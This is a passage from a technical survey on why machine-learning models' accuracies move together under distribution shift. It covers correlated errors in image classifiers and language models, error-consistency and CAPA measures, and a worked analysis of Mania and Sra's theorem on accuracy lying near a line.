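Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a single architecture and training recipe. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied the data, tokenizer, architecture and training settings to see what shifts the curve, comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints, the saved states of models during training. Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from a dataset shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually had a minor effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text by a quite different mechanism. Model size, the length of text a model handles at once, the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay made almost no difference.

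The table gives their results for models of about 420 million parameters (adjustable weights) after training on about 8 billion tokens. Validation loss is averaged over five general text collections, and task loss over five multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Pretraining text | Architecture | Validation loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
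| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, 3.58, but their task losses differ by 0.74. More than four fifths of this gap comes from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The FineWeb-Edu model's advantage there is unsurprising, since it was trained on selected educational web pages. The C4 model has the lower loss on two of the other four benchmarks. The effect of the pretraining text therefore depends heavily on the task, and an average can hide this.

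Architecture matters much less, but it may still have some effect. With FineWeb-Edu, Llama has a lower validation loss than Mamba but a task loss 0.16 higher. A pair of smaller models trained on the same text has a gap of 0.18 in the same direction, so the difference is probably not just noise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that some existing models lay noticeably off the curves of their own models, even though they shared the same architecture and pretraining text. They suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test this.

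Loss curves are related to collinearity but cannot replace evidence about it. A task loss leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers, which also affect whether the model chooses the right one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report a Mamba model whose loss on a set of difficult science questions closely follows the fitted curve, even though its accuracy never rises above chance. A ranking by accuracy would be meaningless in that case.

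### The same architecture trained on new data

Model collinearity concerns a fixed classifier tested on two distributions. A different question is whether an architecture that does well on one dataset also does well when trained on another. Training the architecture on each dataset produces two classifiers with different weights and often different classes to choose from, and each is tested on data like its own training data. The two questions are easy to confuse because both lead to a plot of accuracy on one dataset against accuracy on another.

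In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset with the same dimensions as ImageNet, a thousand classes with a thousand images each, but made it different in most other respects. They excluded ImageNet's classes and chose others that were largely unrelated to one another. They took the images from a general web crawl and used a text model to match them to classes by their captions. No human checked the labels, so many are wrong. They then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to recent transformers and convolutional networks. The architectures needed some adjustment to train well on the new data, so to keep the comparison fair, they fixed in advance a small set of hyperparameters to tune and gave every architecture the same tuning budget.

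The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Their accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so on both datasets the best architecture was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet. However, the nine were chosen because each marked a notable change in design, and adjacent architectures in the ImageNet ranking are on average about 3.5 points apart, so the result does not show that architectures with closer accuracies would keep their order.

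Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*. They fine-tuned 19 architectures pretrained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets collected for practical purposes. Over the whole range, better ImageNet models seemed to do better on these tasks, but most of the benefit disappeared among models above 70% on ImageNet. The table gives the correlation and slope for those models, with every performance measure converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

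| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The slope column is more useful than the correlation column because correlation, like R², depends on the range of models. Melanoma has the highest correlation, but a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to only half a point on the melanoma task. For proteins, the same gain corresponds to 2.9 points. From AlexNet to the best architecture, scores on ImageNot rise about 0.7 points for every point on ImageNet, although that figure includes the large early improvements.

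The difference in range explains some of the disagreement, but ImageNot also kept the order of recent architectures. The studies also differ in fine-tuning, and ImageNet pretraining might help weaker architectures catch up. However, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt cite contrary evidence from Tuggener and colleagues, who studied 500 convolutional networks on other datasets, several of which did not come from the web. Performance on those datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy after training from scratch and better after fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues had also found that better ImageNet architectures gave consistent gains on benchmarks collected from the web, across a range of architectures similar to the practical study's.

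Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt conclude that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy well on other web datasets but less well on many practical tasks. ImageNot fits this pattern because its images come from the web, even though its classes are unfamiliar. Dataset size may also matter, since ImageNot has about a million images and each of the practical datasets has fewer than 50,000 for training. None of these studies varied size and source separately.

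A flat slope could also mean that the models had reached the highest possible score on a task. This is plausible for the satellite images, where accuracies were already between 98% and 99.4%, but not for diabetic eye disease, where the winners of a public competition had scored higher. With larger images, more varied training images and extra data, the older ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on the competition's scale, where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades, and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Inception-ResNet v2 also scored 0.896, but the winning team had reached 0.927 with the same architecture by training it differently.

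## How often different classifiers make the same mistakes

Two classifiers that are both 75% accurate may fail on the same quarter of the images, or on two quarters with no images in common. A shift toward images that one classifier gets wrong lowers both accuracies equally if the classifiers fail on the same images, but may lower only one if they fail on different images. Researchers have to compare models example by example to find out why their accuracies move together.

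The simplest measure is model similarity, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong on an example. Accurate models have a fairly high similarity by chance alone. If models with accuracies μ1 and μ2 made their mistakes independently, both would be right with probability μ1μ2 and both wrong with probability (1 − μ1)(1 − μ2), so their similarity would be

μ1μ2 + (1 − μ1)(1 − μ2)

This gives 0.82 for two models with 90% accuracy and 0.5 for two models with 50% accuracy. A measured similarity between two models means little unless it is compared with the value for their accuracies.

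Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected. The mean similarity across all 2,145 pairs was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models made mistakes independently. On 55.9% of the test images, at least 60 of the 66 models were right, and on 4.7%, all 66 were wrong. If models with the same average accuracy (75.6%) made mistakes independently, at least 60 would be right on well under 1% of the images, and all 66 would be wrong on practically none.

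### Dominance probability

Similarity does not show which of two models is right when they differ. The dominance probability does: it is the probability that the less accurate model is right where the more accurate one is wrong. Let d be this probability, and let b be the probability that only the more accurate model is right. The examples that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so the accuracy gap is b − d. The models differ on a share b + d of the examples, and b is the gap plus d. Therefore

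similarity = 1 − (b + d) = 1 − (accuracy gap) − 2 × (dominance probability)

The table works this out for accuracies of 70% and 80%. The last column is for ordered models, whose dominance probability is zero.

| | Independent mistakes | Similarity of 0.85 | Ordered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| Only the 80% model right | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Only the 70% model right (dominance) | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0 |
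| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Similarity | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

With these accuracies, no pair of models can have a similarity above 0.90, so 0.85 is close to the maximum. The weaker model is right and the better one wrong on only one example in forty, compared with one in seven if their errors were independent. Mania and Sra build their proof on dominance because whether a given similarity is high or low depends on the models' accuracies.

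For the 66 ImageNet models, they found that every pair had a dominance probability below 0.09, and 76% of pairs were below 0.05. The probability fell as the accuracy gap between two models grew, which they take to mean that the more accurate a model is, the more it dominates weaker ones.

Part of that fall would occur even if the models made mistakes independently. The dominance probability would then be μ1(1 − μ2), where μ1 is the lower accuracy. For the least and most accurate models in the collection, at 21% and 83%, this is 0.036, so a low measured value for such a pair is weak evidence that the models make the same mistakes. For two models at 76% it is 0.18, at least twice any value that Mania and Sra measured. The main evidence therefore comes from pairs of similar accuracy, whose order is also the least certain under a shift.

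### Similar models and a reused test set

Researchers first used these measurements to help explain why Recht and colleagues had found so little overfitting after years of tests on the same images. A test set is a sample, so a model's measured accuracy differs by chance from its true accuracy. The more models researchers test, the more likely at least one measurement is to be badly off. The usual calculation, called a union bound, adds up the risk for each model. But if two models are right on nearly the same examples, an unlucky sample distorts both measurements together, so the sum counts the same risk twice.

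Mania and colleagues derived a bound that corrects for this. They asked how many models one can test on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of its true value. For models with an accuracy of 75.6%, the usual calculation gives 257,397. If every pair of models has a similarity of at least 0.85, the new bound gives about four times as many.

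This gain is smaller than it sounds because the margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. Even if the models were not similar at all, testing four times as many would widen the margin by about a twentieth of a point. The calculation also treats 0.85 as a minimum, although it was the average in the real collection.

The test set could be used to evaluate far more models, about a hundred million, under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on all the others. Mania and colleagues note that this assumption is not exactly true, because real models also make the same mistakes on the harder images. They expect these shared mistakes to raise the number further.

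These figures apply to models that researchers choose before seeing any results. In practice, researchers look at the scores before deciding what to try next, so a bound has to cover every model they might have tested. Even a short series of choices can lead to a hundred million possible models. To test whether models remain similar in such a search, Mania and colleagues ran an automatic search for good architectures on CIFAR-10. Twenty configurations picked at random from it had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and a mean similarity of 97.5%, which raises the permitted number of models by a factor of 9.9. For the 20 configurations that scored highest in the search, the factor was 12.

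This similarity slows overfitting, but models can still improve. By the identity above, the accuracies of two models can differ by as much as one minus their similarity, so models with a similarity of 0.85 can differ by up to 15 percentage points.

### Adjusting for chance

The CIFAR-10 models seem far more alike than the ImageNet models, with a similarity of 0.975 against 0.85. But they are also far more accurate, which leaves them less room to differ. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure in 2020 that allows for this, which they called error consistency:

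error consistency = (similarity − similarity under independence) / (1 − similarity under independence)

One measure of how much models' mistakes overlap is the observed similarity minus the similarity expected under independence, divided by the largest value that difference could take. It is 0 for models that err independently and 1 for models that make mistakes on exactly the same examples. The ImageNet averages give (0.85 − 0.62)/0.38, or about 0.6. For the CIFAR-10 models, independence would give a similarity of 0.938, so the measure is (0.975 − 0.938)/0.062, also about 0.6. By this measure, the models in the two collections are about equally similar.

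Error consistency does not fully adjust for differences in accuracy. Ordered models with accuracies of 70% and 80% have an error consistency of only 0.74, even though they are as similar as those accuracies allow. A low value can therefore come from unequal accuracies as well as from different mistakes.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong but give different answers. Similarity and error consistency count this as agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer among the questions they both got wrong. It used the published answers behind two language model rankings, Stanford's Helm and a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

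| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have by picking wrong options at random. That baseline is easy to exceed because it assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely. If a question has one natural mistake, models with nothing else in common will make it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others and that their measure doesn't account for this.

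Differences between pairs are more informative, since all the pairs are tested on the same questions. On Helm, a regression predicts an agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted agreement rises to 0.74. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 0.05, a shared company adds 0.07 and a shared architecture adds 0.08. These factors, with others such as model size, account for about a third of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face. On Helm, company and accuracy account for about 61%.

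Models from different companies may be nearly the same. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed error consistency in two ways. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that a model gives to all the options instead of its top choice alone. The observed agreement on a question is the sum, over the options, of the product of the two models' probabilities. This is the chance that the two would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For chance agreement, let p̄1 and p̄2 be the average probabilities that the models give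 to the right answer. With m options per question,

chance agreement = p̄1 p̄2 + (1 − p̄1)(1 − p̄2) / (m − 1)

CAPA is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (exam-style questions) and Big-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks). They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

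CAPA uses probabilities, so it depends on the models' confidence as well as their shared mistakes. Two identical models that give every right answer a probability of 1/2 and each of three wrong answers 1/6 have an observed agreement of 1/4 + 3/36 = 1/3. This equals the chance agreement, so their CAPA is 0 even though they never differ. If more accurate models are also more confident, that alone could raise CAPA. But confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues found the same upward trend with a version of CAPA that uses only the top choices, and with ordinary error consistency. Only a measure of distance between the probability distributions showed no clear trend.

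Both studies found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, which also biases the results when one language model grades another. The studies date from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the trend could have continued or levelled off.

### Mistakes of models and of people

Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison, using people's answers from an existing dataset and testing models on the same images. The task was to sort photographs into 16 categories after distortions such as blur, noise or reduced contrast. Four people had judged the images in each distorted condition. Because amounts of blur and noise are hard to compare directly, Xu and colleagues grouped the conditions by how much each lowered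 human accuracy.

For almost all the models, two people's mistakes overlapped more than a person's and the model's did. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text as CLIP does, were among the closest to people at every severity of distortion. Under mild distortions, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were, although the transformers were usually more accurate on clear images. Under severe distortions, the transformers were closer to people, and the error consistency between convolutional networks and people approached zero for strong blur and noise.

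These results imply that which images are hard depends partly on the observer. A person and a model share fewer mistakes than two people with the same accuracies. If each image had one level of difficulty for all observers, and mistakes were otherwise random, the overlap would be about the same in both cases. In Recht and colleagues' small test on CIFAR-10, too, the new images were harder for the models but not noticeably harder for people.

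Some mistakes come from the image itself. When a person and a model both misclassified a mildly distorted image, several of the models chose the person's wrong category almost as often as a second person did. A distorted image can evidently lead very different observers to the same wrong answer. Tempting wrong options on an exam question could have the same effect, which would raise Kim and colleagues' figures for all pairs of models.

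### Why the mistakes coincide

Mania and colleagues did not determine why the models are similar. Possible causes include examples that are hard for every model, shared training data, shared architecture and wrong labels in the test set.

Difficulty alone could produce the average similarity on ImageNet. Suppose every model gets the same 65% of the images right because they are easy, and has a 31% chance of being right on each of the others, independently of the other models. Each model then has an accuracy of about 76%, and any two have a similarity of 0.85. An average similarity therefore cannot separate difficulty from other causes. But one can test whether all pairs with the same accuracies have the same similarity, however the models were made, as they would in this scenario.

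In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) trained or collected 82 models and compared them with a standard ImageNet network, a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.5%. For the main comparison they kept only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would have little effect. They measured the share of test images on which exactly one model in each pair was right, which is one minus the similarity. The table gives some of their results, with the error consistency that follows from each pair's accuracies.

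| Compared with the ResNet-50 | Main difference | Only one model right | Similarity | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | random starting weights | 8.5% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | architecture | 10.8% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | architecture | 14.7% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | training objective | 12.8% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Small CLIP, final layer trained on ImageNet | data and objective | 16.9% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
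| ALIGN, zero-shot | data and objective, no ImageNet training | 23.0% | 0.77 | 0.37 |

SimCLR first learns from ImageNet's images without their labels, by matching altered versions of the same image, and uses the labels only in a final stage. ALIGN, like CLIP, learns from images and text collected from the web.

The similarities range from 0.77 to 0.92 at nearly equal accuracy, so difficulty cannot be the only cause, though it may be a large one. ALIGN and the ResNet-50 were made in almost entirely different ways, yet their error consistency is still about half that of two runs of the same network. Most of that consistency could come from some images being harder than others for all models.

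Goel and colleagues also tested whether difficulty explains the overlap. They grouped questions by the share of language models that answered them correctly and measured CAPA within each group. If difficulty explained all the overlap, models should agree little more than chance on questions of equal difficulty. Instead, CAPA was about the same at every difficulty level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. Some of this agreement could still arise because questions of equal difficulty may differ in how tempting their wrong answers are.

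Different random starting weights are enough to keep two models from being exactly ordered. By the identity, the two ResNet-50 runs have a dominance probability of about 0.04. Most pairs in Mania and Sra's collection have values below 0.05, which is therefore about as low as one can expect for models of similar accuracy. ALIGN and the ResNet-50 have a dominance probability of 0.11, higher than any pair in that collection.

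Training data seems to matter most, but Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not vary it alone. Their models trained on other datasets often also differ from the ResNet-50 in architecture and objective. One of these models is a small vision transformer trained with labels on a larger version of ImageNet. It differs from the ResNet-50 on 12.5% of the images, fewer than the transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet does, so more data of the same kind evidently does not make a model's mistakes unusual.

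None of the least similar models was trained on ImageNet. The closest comparison is the small CLIP network, which has an error consistency of 0.38 with the ResNet-50 when used zero-shot and 0.54 with a final layer trained on ImageNet. Some of this increase comes from its accuracy rising from 63% to 76%, which is nearly equal to the ResNet-50's. But the increase is consistent with Andreassen and colleagues' finding that CLIP's effective robustness was lower after such training. Training on ImageNet seems to move a model closer to the line and make its mistakes more like those of other ImageNet models.

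Differently trained models are also good at different things, so it is worth combining their predictions. The small CLIP network did better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural classes, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect is due to CLIP's training data. Combining two ResNet-50s gave an accuracy of 77.3%, while combining a ResNet-50 with ALIGN gave 83.4%. Even adding the zero-shot CLIP network, which was only 63% accurate on its own, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to about 78%, which suggests that CLIP was right on some images the ResNet-50 got wrong.

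The evidence on architecture is mixed. In the table, the vision transformer trained on ImageNet is less similar to the ResNet-50 than the other convolutional network is, so architecture has some effect even when the data stay the same. The effect of shared architecture that Kim and colleagues measured in language models may come partly from shared weights, because developers often build several models from one published model.

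Goel and colleagues compared two models from one developer, the transformer Falcon3 and a version based on Mamba, with transformers from Meta and Mistral. Before instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests), the Falcon transformer was more similar to the Mamba version (CAPA 0.06) than to the other transformers (0.02 to 0.04). After instruction tuning, it was more similar to the other transformers (0.16 to 0.17) than to the Mamba version (0.11). Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Four transformer comparisons are weak evidence, and the reversal shows that a shared developer does not always matter more than a shared architecture. The general increase in CAPA after instruction tuning fits their suggestion that developers use similar data for it, but more confident predictions would also raise CAPA.

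None of these experiments tested how much wrong labels contribute to the similarity. If a photograph of a cat has the label "dog", every model that recognizes the cat counts as wrong, so mislabelled images make good models seem alike. On 4.7% of ImageNet images, all 66 models were wrong. Even if all of those images were mislabelled, a rough estimate is that leaving them out would lower the average error consistency only from about 0.6 to about 0.54. This estimate does not cover mislabelled images that some models got "right" by predicting the same wrong label, perhaps because the error is common in the training set. Measuring similarity again on a test set with corrected labels would show how much those images add to it.

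## The proof that similar classifiers must lie near a line

In a paper published in 2020 and revised in 2021, Mania and Sra proved a theorem based on the overlap in models' mistakes. They assume that weaker models are rarely right where better models are wrong, and that the shift changes certain probabilities only moderately. If both assumptions hold, the models' accuracies on the two distributions must lie near a line. The proof depends only on how often each combination of models is right, and uses no facts about neural networks, images or training.

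### The two conditions

Let P be the original distribution and Q the shifted one. Let models 1, 2 and 3 be any three models, ordered from least to most accurate on P. Each model is right or wrong on each example, so each example has eight possible outcomes. Let p3 be the probability under P that only model 3 is right, p23 the probability that only models 2 and 3 are right, and p123 the probability that all three are right. The same symbols with q in place of p are the probabilities under Q. A model's accuracy is the total probability of the outcomes in which it is right.

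Every pair of models must have a dominance probability of at most ζ, a small number. For models 1 and 2, this probability is p1 + p13.

The condition on the distributions concerns only the six mixed outcomes, in which some of the three models are right and some are wrong. For each mixed outcome A, Mania and Sra require

(1 − δ1) · P(A) − ν1 ≤ Q(A) ≤ (1 + δ2) · P(A) + ν2

The numbers δ1 and δ2 limit how much the probability of an outcome may fall or rise in proportion to its original value. The numbers ν1 and ν2 are small fixed allowances that matter mainly for rare outcomes. For example, an outcome with probability zero under P may have a probability of up to ν2 under Q. On a plot of Q(A) against P(A), the two limits form a wedge around the diagonal. If the mixed outcomes of every triple of models lie inside the wedge, Mania and Sra call the distributions (δ1, δ2, ν1, ν2)-close. Differential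 privacy, a method of protecting personal data, also uses inequalities of this form to compare an algorithm's outputs on two different databases.

The probability that all three models are right and the probability that all three are wrong can change by any amount without affecting how close the points are to a line. The first is part of all three accuracies, so a change in it moves the three points up or down together, and the second isn't part of any of them.

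A shift can therefore satisfy this condition and still reduce accuracy a lot. Suppose 30% of examples change from ones every model gets right to ones every model gets wrong, and nothing else changes. Models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy fall to 30%, 40% and 50%, and their points still lie exactly on a line. The classical bounds on target error could not explain such a case.

Mania and Sra measured closeness on their 66 ImageNet models, which form 45,760 triples with 274,560 mixed outcomes. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, all of these outcomes lie inside the wedge with δ1 = 0.31, δ2 = 0.38, ν1 = 0.005 and ν2 = 0.008. An outcome with a probability of 10% on ImageNet therefore has one between 6.4% and 14.6% on ImageNetV2. About 95% of the outcomes fit into a much narrower wedge, with δ1 = 0, δ2 = 0.25 and ν1 = ν2 = 0.005. In that wedge, a 10% outcome on ImageNet would have a probability between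 9.5% and 13% on ImageNetV2.

### Three ordered models

The proof is simplest for ordered models, where each model gets right everything that a weaker one gets right. Only four outcomes can then happen under P, and the accuracies are

- model 1: p123
- model 2: p123 + p23
- model 3: p123 + p23 + p3

So p23 is the accuracy gap between models 1 and 2, and p3 is the gap between models 2 and 3. Assume for the moment that the models are also ordered under Q. The line through the points for models 1 and 3 then has slope (q23 + q3)/(p23 + p3). At the ID accuracy of model 2, its height is q123 plus p23 times that slope, while the OOD accuracy of model 2 is q123 + q23. Subtracting one from the other gives

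residual = |p23 · q3 − p3 · q23| / (p23 + p3)

or, written differently,

residual = [p23 · p3 / (p23 + p3)] × |q3/p3 − q23/p23|

The ratio q23/p23 is the factor by which the shift multiplies the frequency of examples that separate model 1 from model 2. The ratio q3/p3 is the corresponding factor for examples that separate model 2 from model 3. If the two factors are equal, the three points lie exactly on a line whose slope is that factor. For ordered models, the slope of 1.11 from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 would mean that, for any two models, images that the better one gets right and the weaker one gets wrong became about 11% more common.

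Closeness keeps both factors roughly between 1 − δ1 and 1 + δ2, so they can differ by at most δ1 + δ2. The allowances loosen this a little. They also let outcomes occur under Q that were impossible under P, such as model 1 being right where the others are wrong. Adding up the worst cases gives

residual ≤ (δ1 + δ2) · p23 · p3 / (p23 + p3) + ν1 + 2ν2

This is essentially Mania and Sra's Proposition 1. In their appendix, they use a slightly looser form that replaces the last two terms with three times the larger of ν1 and ν2.

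If models 1, 2 and 3 have ID accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, both gaps are 0.1 and the fraction is 0.05. For the wedge that contains all the ImageNet outcomes, the first term is then 0.69 × 0.05 = 0.0345, and the allowances add 0.021. The bound is therefore about 0.055, so model 2 can be at most about 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Part of that distance arises only because the line has to pass exactly through models 1 and 3. A parallel line halfway between that line and model 2 misses all three models equally, by half the original distance, or at most about 2.8 points.

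For a larger collection of ordered models, Mania and Sra's Corollary 1 guarantees a line with no residual above

(25/64) · (accuracy range) · (δ1 + δ2)/2 + 3 · max(ν1, ν2)

where the accuracy range is the gap between the weakest and the strongest model. The ImageNet models span about 62 points, so the guarantee would be about 11 points even if they were perfectly ordered. Their largest actual residual on the plain scale is 4.4 points.

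### Models that are only nearly ordered

Real models are not ordered. When dominance probabilities can be above zero, all six mixed outcomes can occur under P, and the number of cases grows quickly. Mania and Sra therefore searched a grid of possible probabilities numerically for the largest residual allowed under the two conditions. With accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, dominance probabilities of up to 0.05 and the wider wedge, they report a maximum of 0.084. A better-placed line again halves this, to 0.042. With the narrower wedge, the maximum is 0.045, and a better-placed line halves it to 0.0225.

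For equally spaced accuracies, one can also find the worst case by hand. Let g be the gap between neighbouring models, d12 the dominance probability of models 1 and 2, and d23 that of models 2 and 3. The residual of model 2 is then the difference between two sums of outcome probabilities,

(q1 + q3)/2 + q13 and (q12 + q23)/2 + q2

Under P, both sums equal (g + d12 + d23)/2, so they cancel. The most damaging shift multiplies every term of one sum by 1 + δ2 and every term of the other by 1 − δ1, and uses up all the allowances. This gives

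residual ≤ (δ1 + δ2) · (g + d12 + d23)/2 + 2(ν1 + ν2)

The formula reproduces Mania and Sra's 0.045 for the narrower wedge but gives 0.095 instead of their 0.084 for the wider one. The following invented case meets all their stated conditions and reaches 0.095, so their grid seems to have missed the worst case.

| Models that are right | Under P | Under Q |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 54% | 50.00% |
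| 2 and 3 | 11% | 7.09% |
| Only 3 | 10% | 14.60% |
| 1 and 3 | 5% | 7.70% |
| Only 2 | 4% | 2.26% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 0.19% |
| Only 1 | 0% | 0.80% |
| None | 15% | 17.36% |

The accuracies go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 58.7%, 59.5% and 79.4%, which puts model 2 9.5 points below the line through the other two. This small correction does not affect the reasoning, but it changes Mania and Sra's guarantee for these three models from 4.2 points to 4.75, half of 9.5.

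In this formula, the residual grows in proportion to the dominance probabilities, at a rate set by δ1 + δ2. Even fairly different models therefore stay near a line if the distributions are very close, and the distributions may differ more if the models are nearly ordered.

In the table, the lead of model 2 over model 1 shrinks from ten points to less than one. The same two conditions determine how large a lead must be for the order to be safe. Suppose two models differ by g in ID accuracy and have dominance probability d. The better model is then the only one of the two to be right with probability g + d. In the worst case the shift shrinks that probability and raises d, and the better model is certain to stay ahead only if

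(1 − δ1) · g > (δ1 + δ2) · d + 2(ν1 + ν2)

With the wider wedge and a dominance probability of 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the better model stays ahead only if its lead is more than 8.8 points. With the narrower wedge, 3.3 points are enough. In the tests of Recht and colleagues, ImageNet models more than 0.8 points apart never changed places. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee most of the stability in the rankings.

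### Why neither condition is enough alone

Mania and Sra give a counterexample for each condition. In one, the models are perfectly ordered but the shift is large, and the residual is 0.2. As an invented example, suppose three ordered models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The shift raises the share of examples that only model 3 gets right from 10% to 45%, and lowers the share that only models 2 and 3 get right from 10% to 5%. If all three models are right on 40% of the shifted examples, their new accuracies are 40%, 45% and 90%. The line through models 1 and 3 puts model 2 at 65%, 20 points too high.

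The models in this example keep their order, and would under any shift, provided that the better model gets right every example that the weaker one does. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) includes a short proof of this and of an exception. The order is certain only if both models face the same distribution. When people choose questions based on what they think a model can do, each model gets its own distribution. People may give the better model harder questions, on which it fails, and keep the weaker model for questions it can answer. The weaker model then has higher accuracy in use.

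In Mania and Sra's other counterexample, the shift is small but the models make their mistakes independently, and the residual is 0.163. This is not extreme for independent models. Independent models with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would have dominance probabilities of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. With these values, the wider ImageNet wedge allows a residual of 0.171, about three times the bound for ordered models. It would even allow the 70% model to score eight points below the 60% model after the shift.

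Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, also built a set of real images on which the order reverses. They followed single images through training and recorded how often models of a given overall accuracy classify each one correctly. For many images this share rises with overall accuracy, but for some it falls. For example, weak models label a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football "Dalmatian", which is correct, while better models also detect the football and become less likely to choose that label.

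Kaplun and colleagues then collected such images into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. To avoid ambiguous images and wrong labels, they kept only the CINIC-10 test images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose, in each of the ten classes, the 100 images on which accuracy fell most as the networks improved. As CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images drops by about 20 points. The selection guarantees some drop for ResNet-18, but accuracy also drops for DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, so many of the same images must mislead both architectures.

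Low dominance probabilities on the original test set could not have prevented this. They mean only that images of this kind are rare there, and CIFAR-10-Neg consists almost entirely of them. The shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-Neg makes a rare outcome many times more likely, which closeness is meant to rule out. An ordinary new test set is unlikely to do this by accident, since Kaplun and colleagues had to search for the images one at a time.

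### How much the theorem explains

Checking closeness requires labels for both test sets, because the probabilities in question are probabilities of being right. With those labels, one can measure every model's accuracy directly. Mania and Sra chose the parameters of their wedge after seeing the results on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the theorem did not predict the line for ImageNetV2. It shows that the line follows from two simpler regularities in the same data. Someone with a new, unlabelled distribution would have to assume the second regularity, closeness.

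The gain is still real, because an accuracy is a single number and closeness concerns thousands of separate outcomes. Some combinations of models could have become five times as likely to be right on the new images, and others one-fifth as likely, but this did not happen for the 66 models. The theorem assumes this closeness and does not explain it. The explanation depends on how people collect test sets.

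Mania and Sra left out the middle-sized of the three Fisher vector models because including it would give the impression that ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are far apart. The model adds 12,870 mixed outcomes. Of these, 666 lie outside the wedge, and 195 of those 666 form three clusters far from the diagonal. Mania and Sra do not know why this model behaves so differently.

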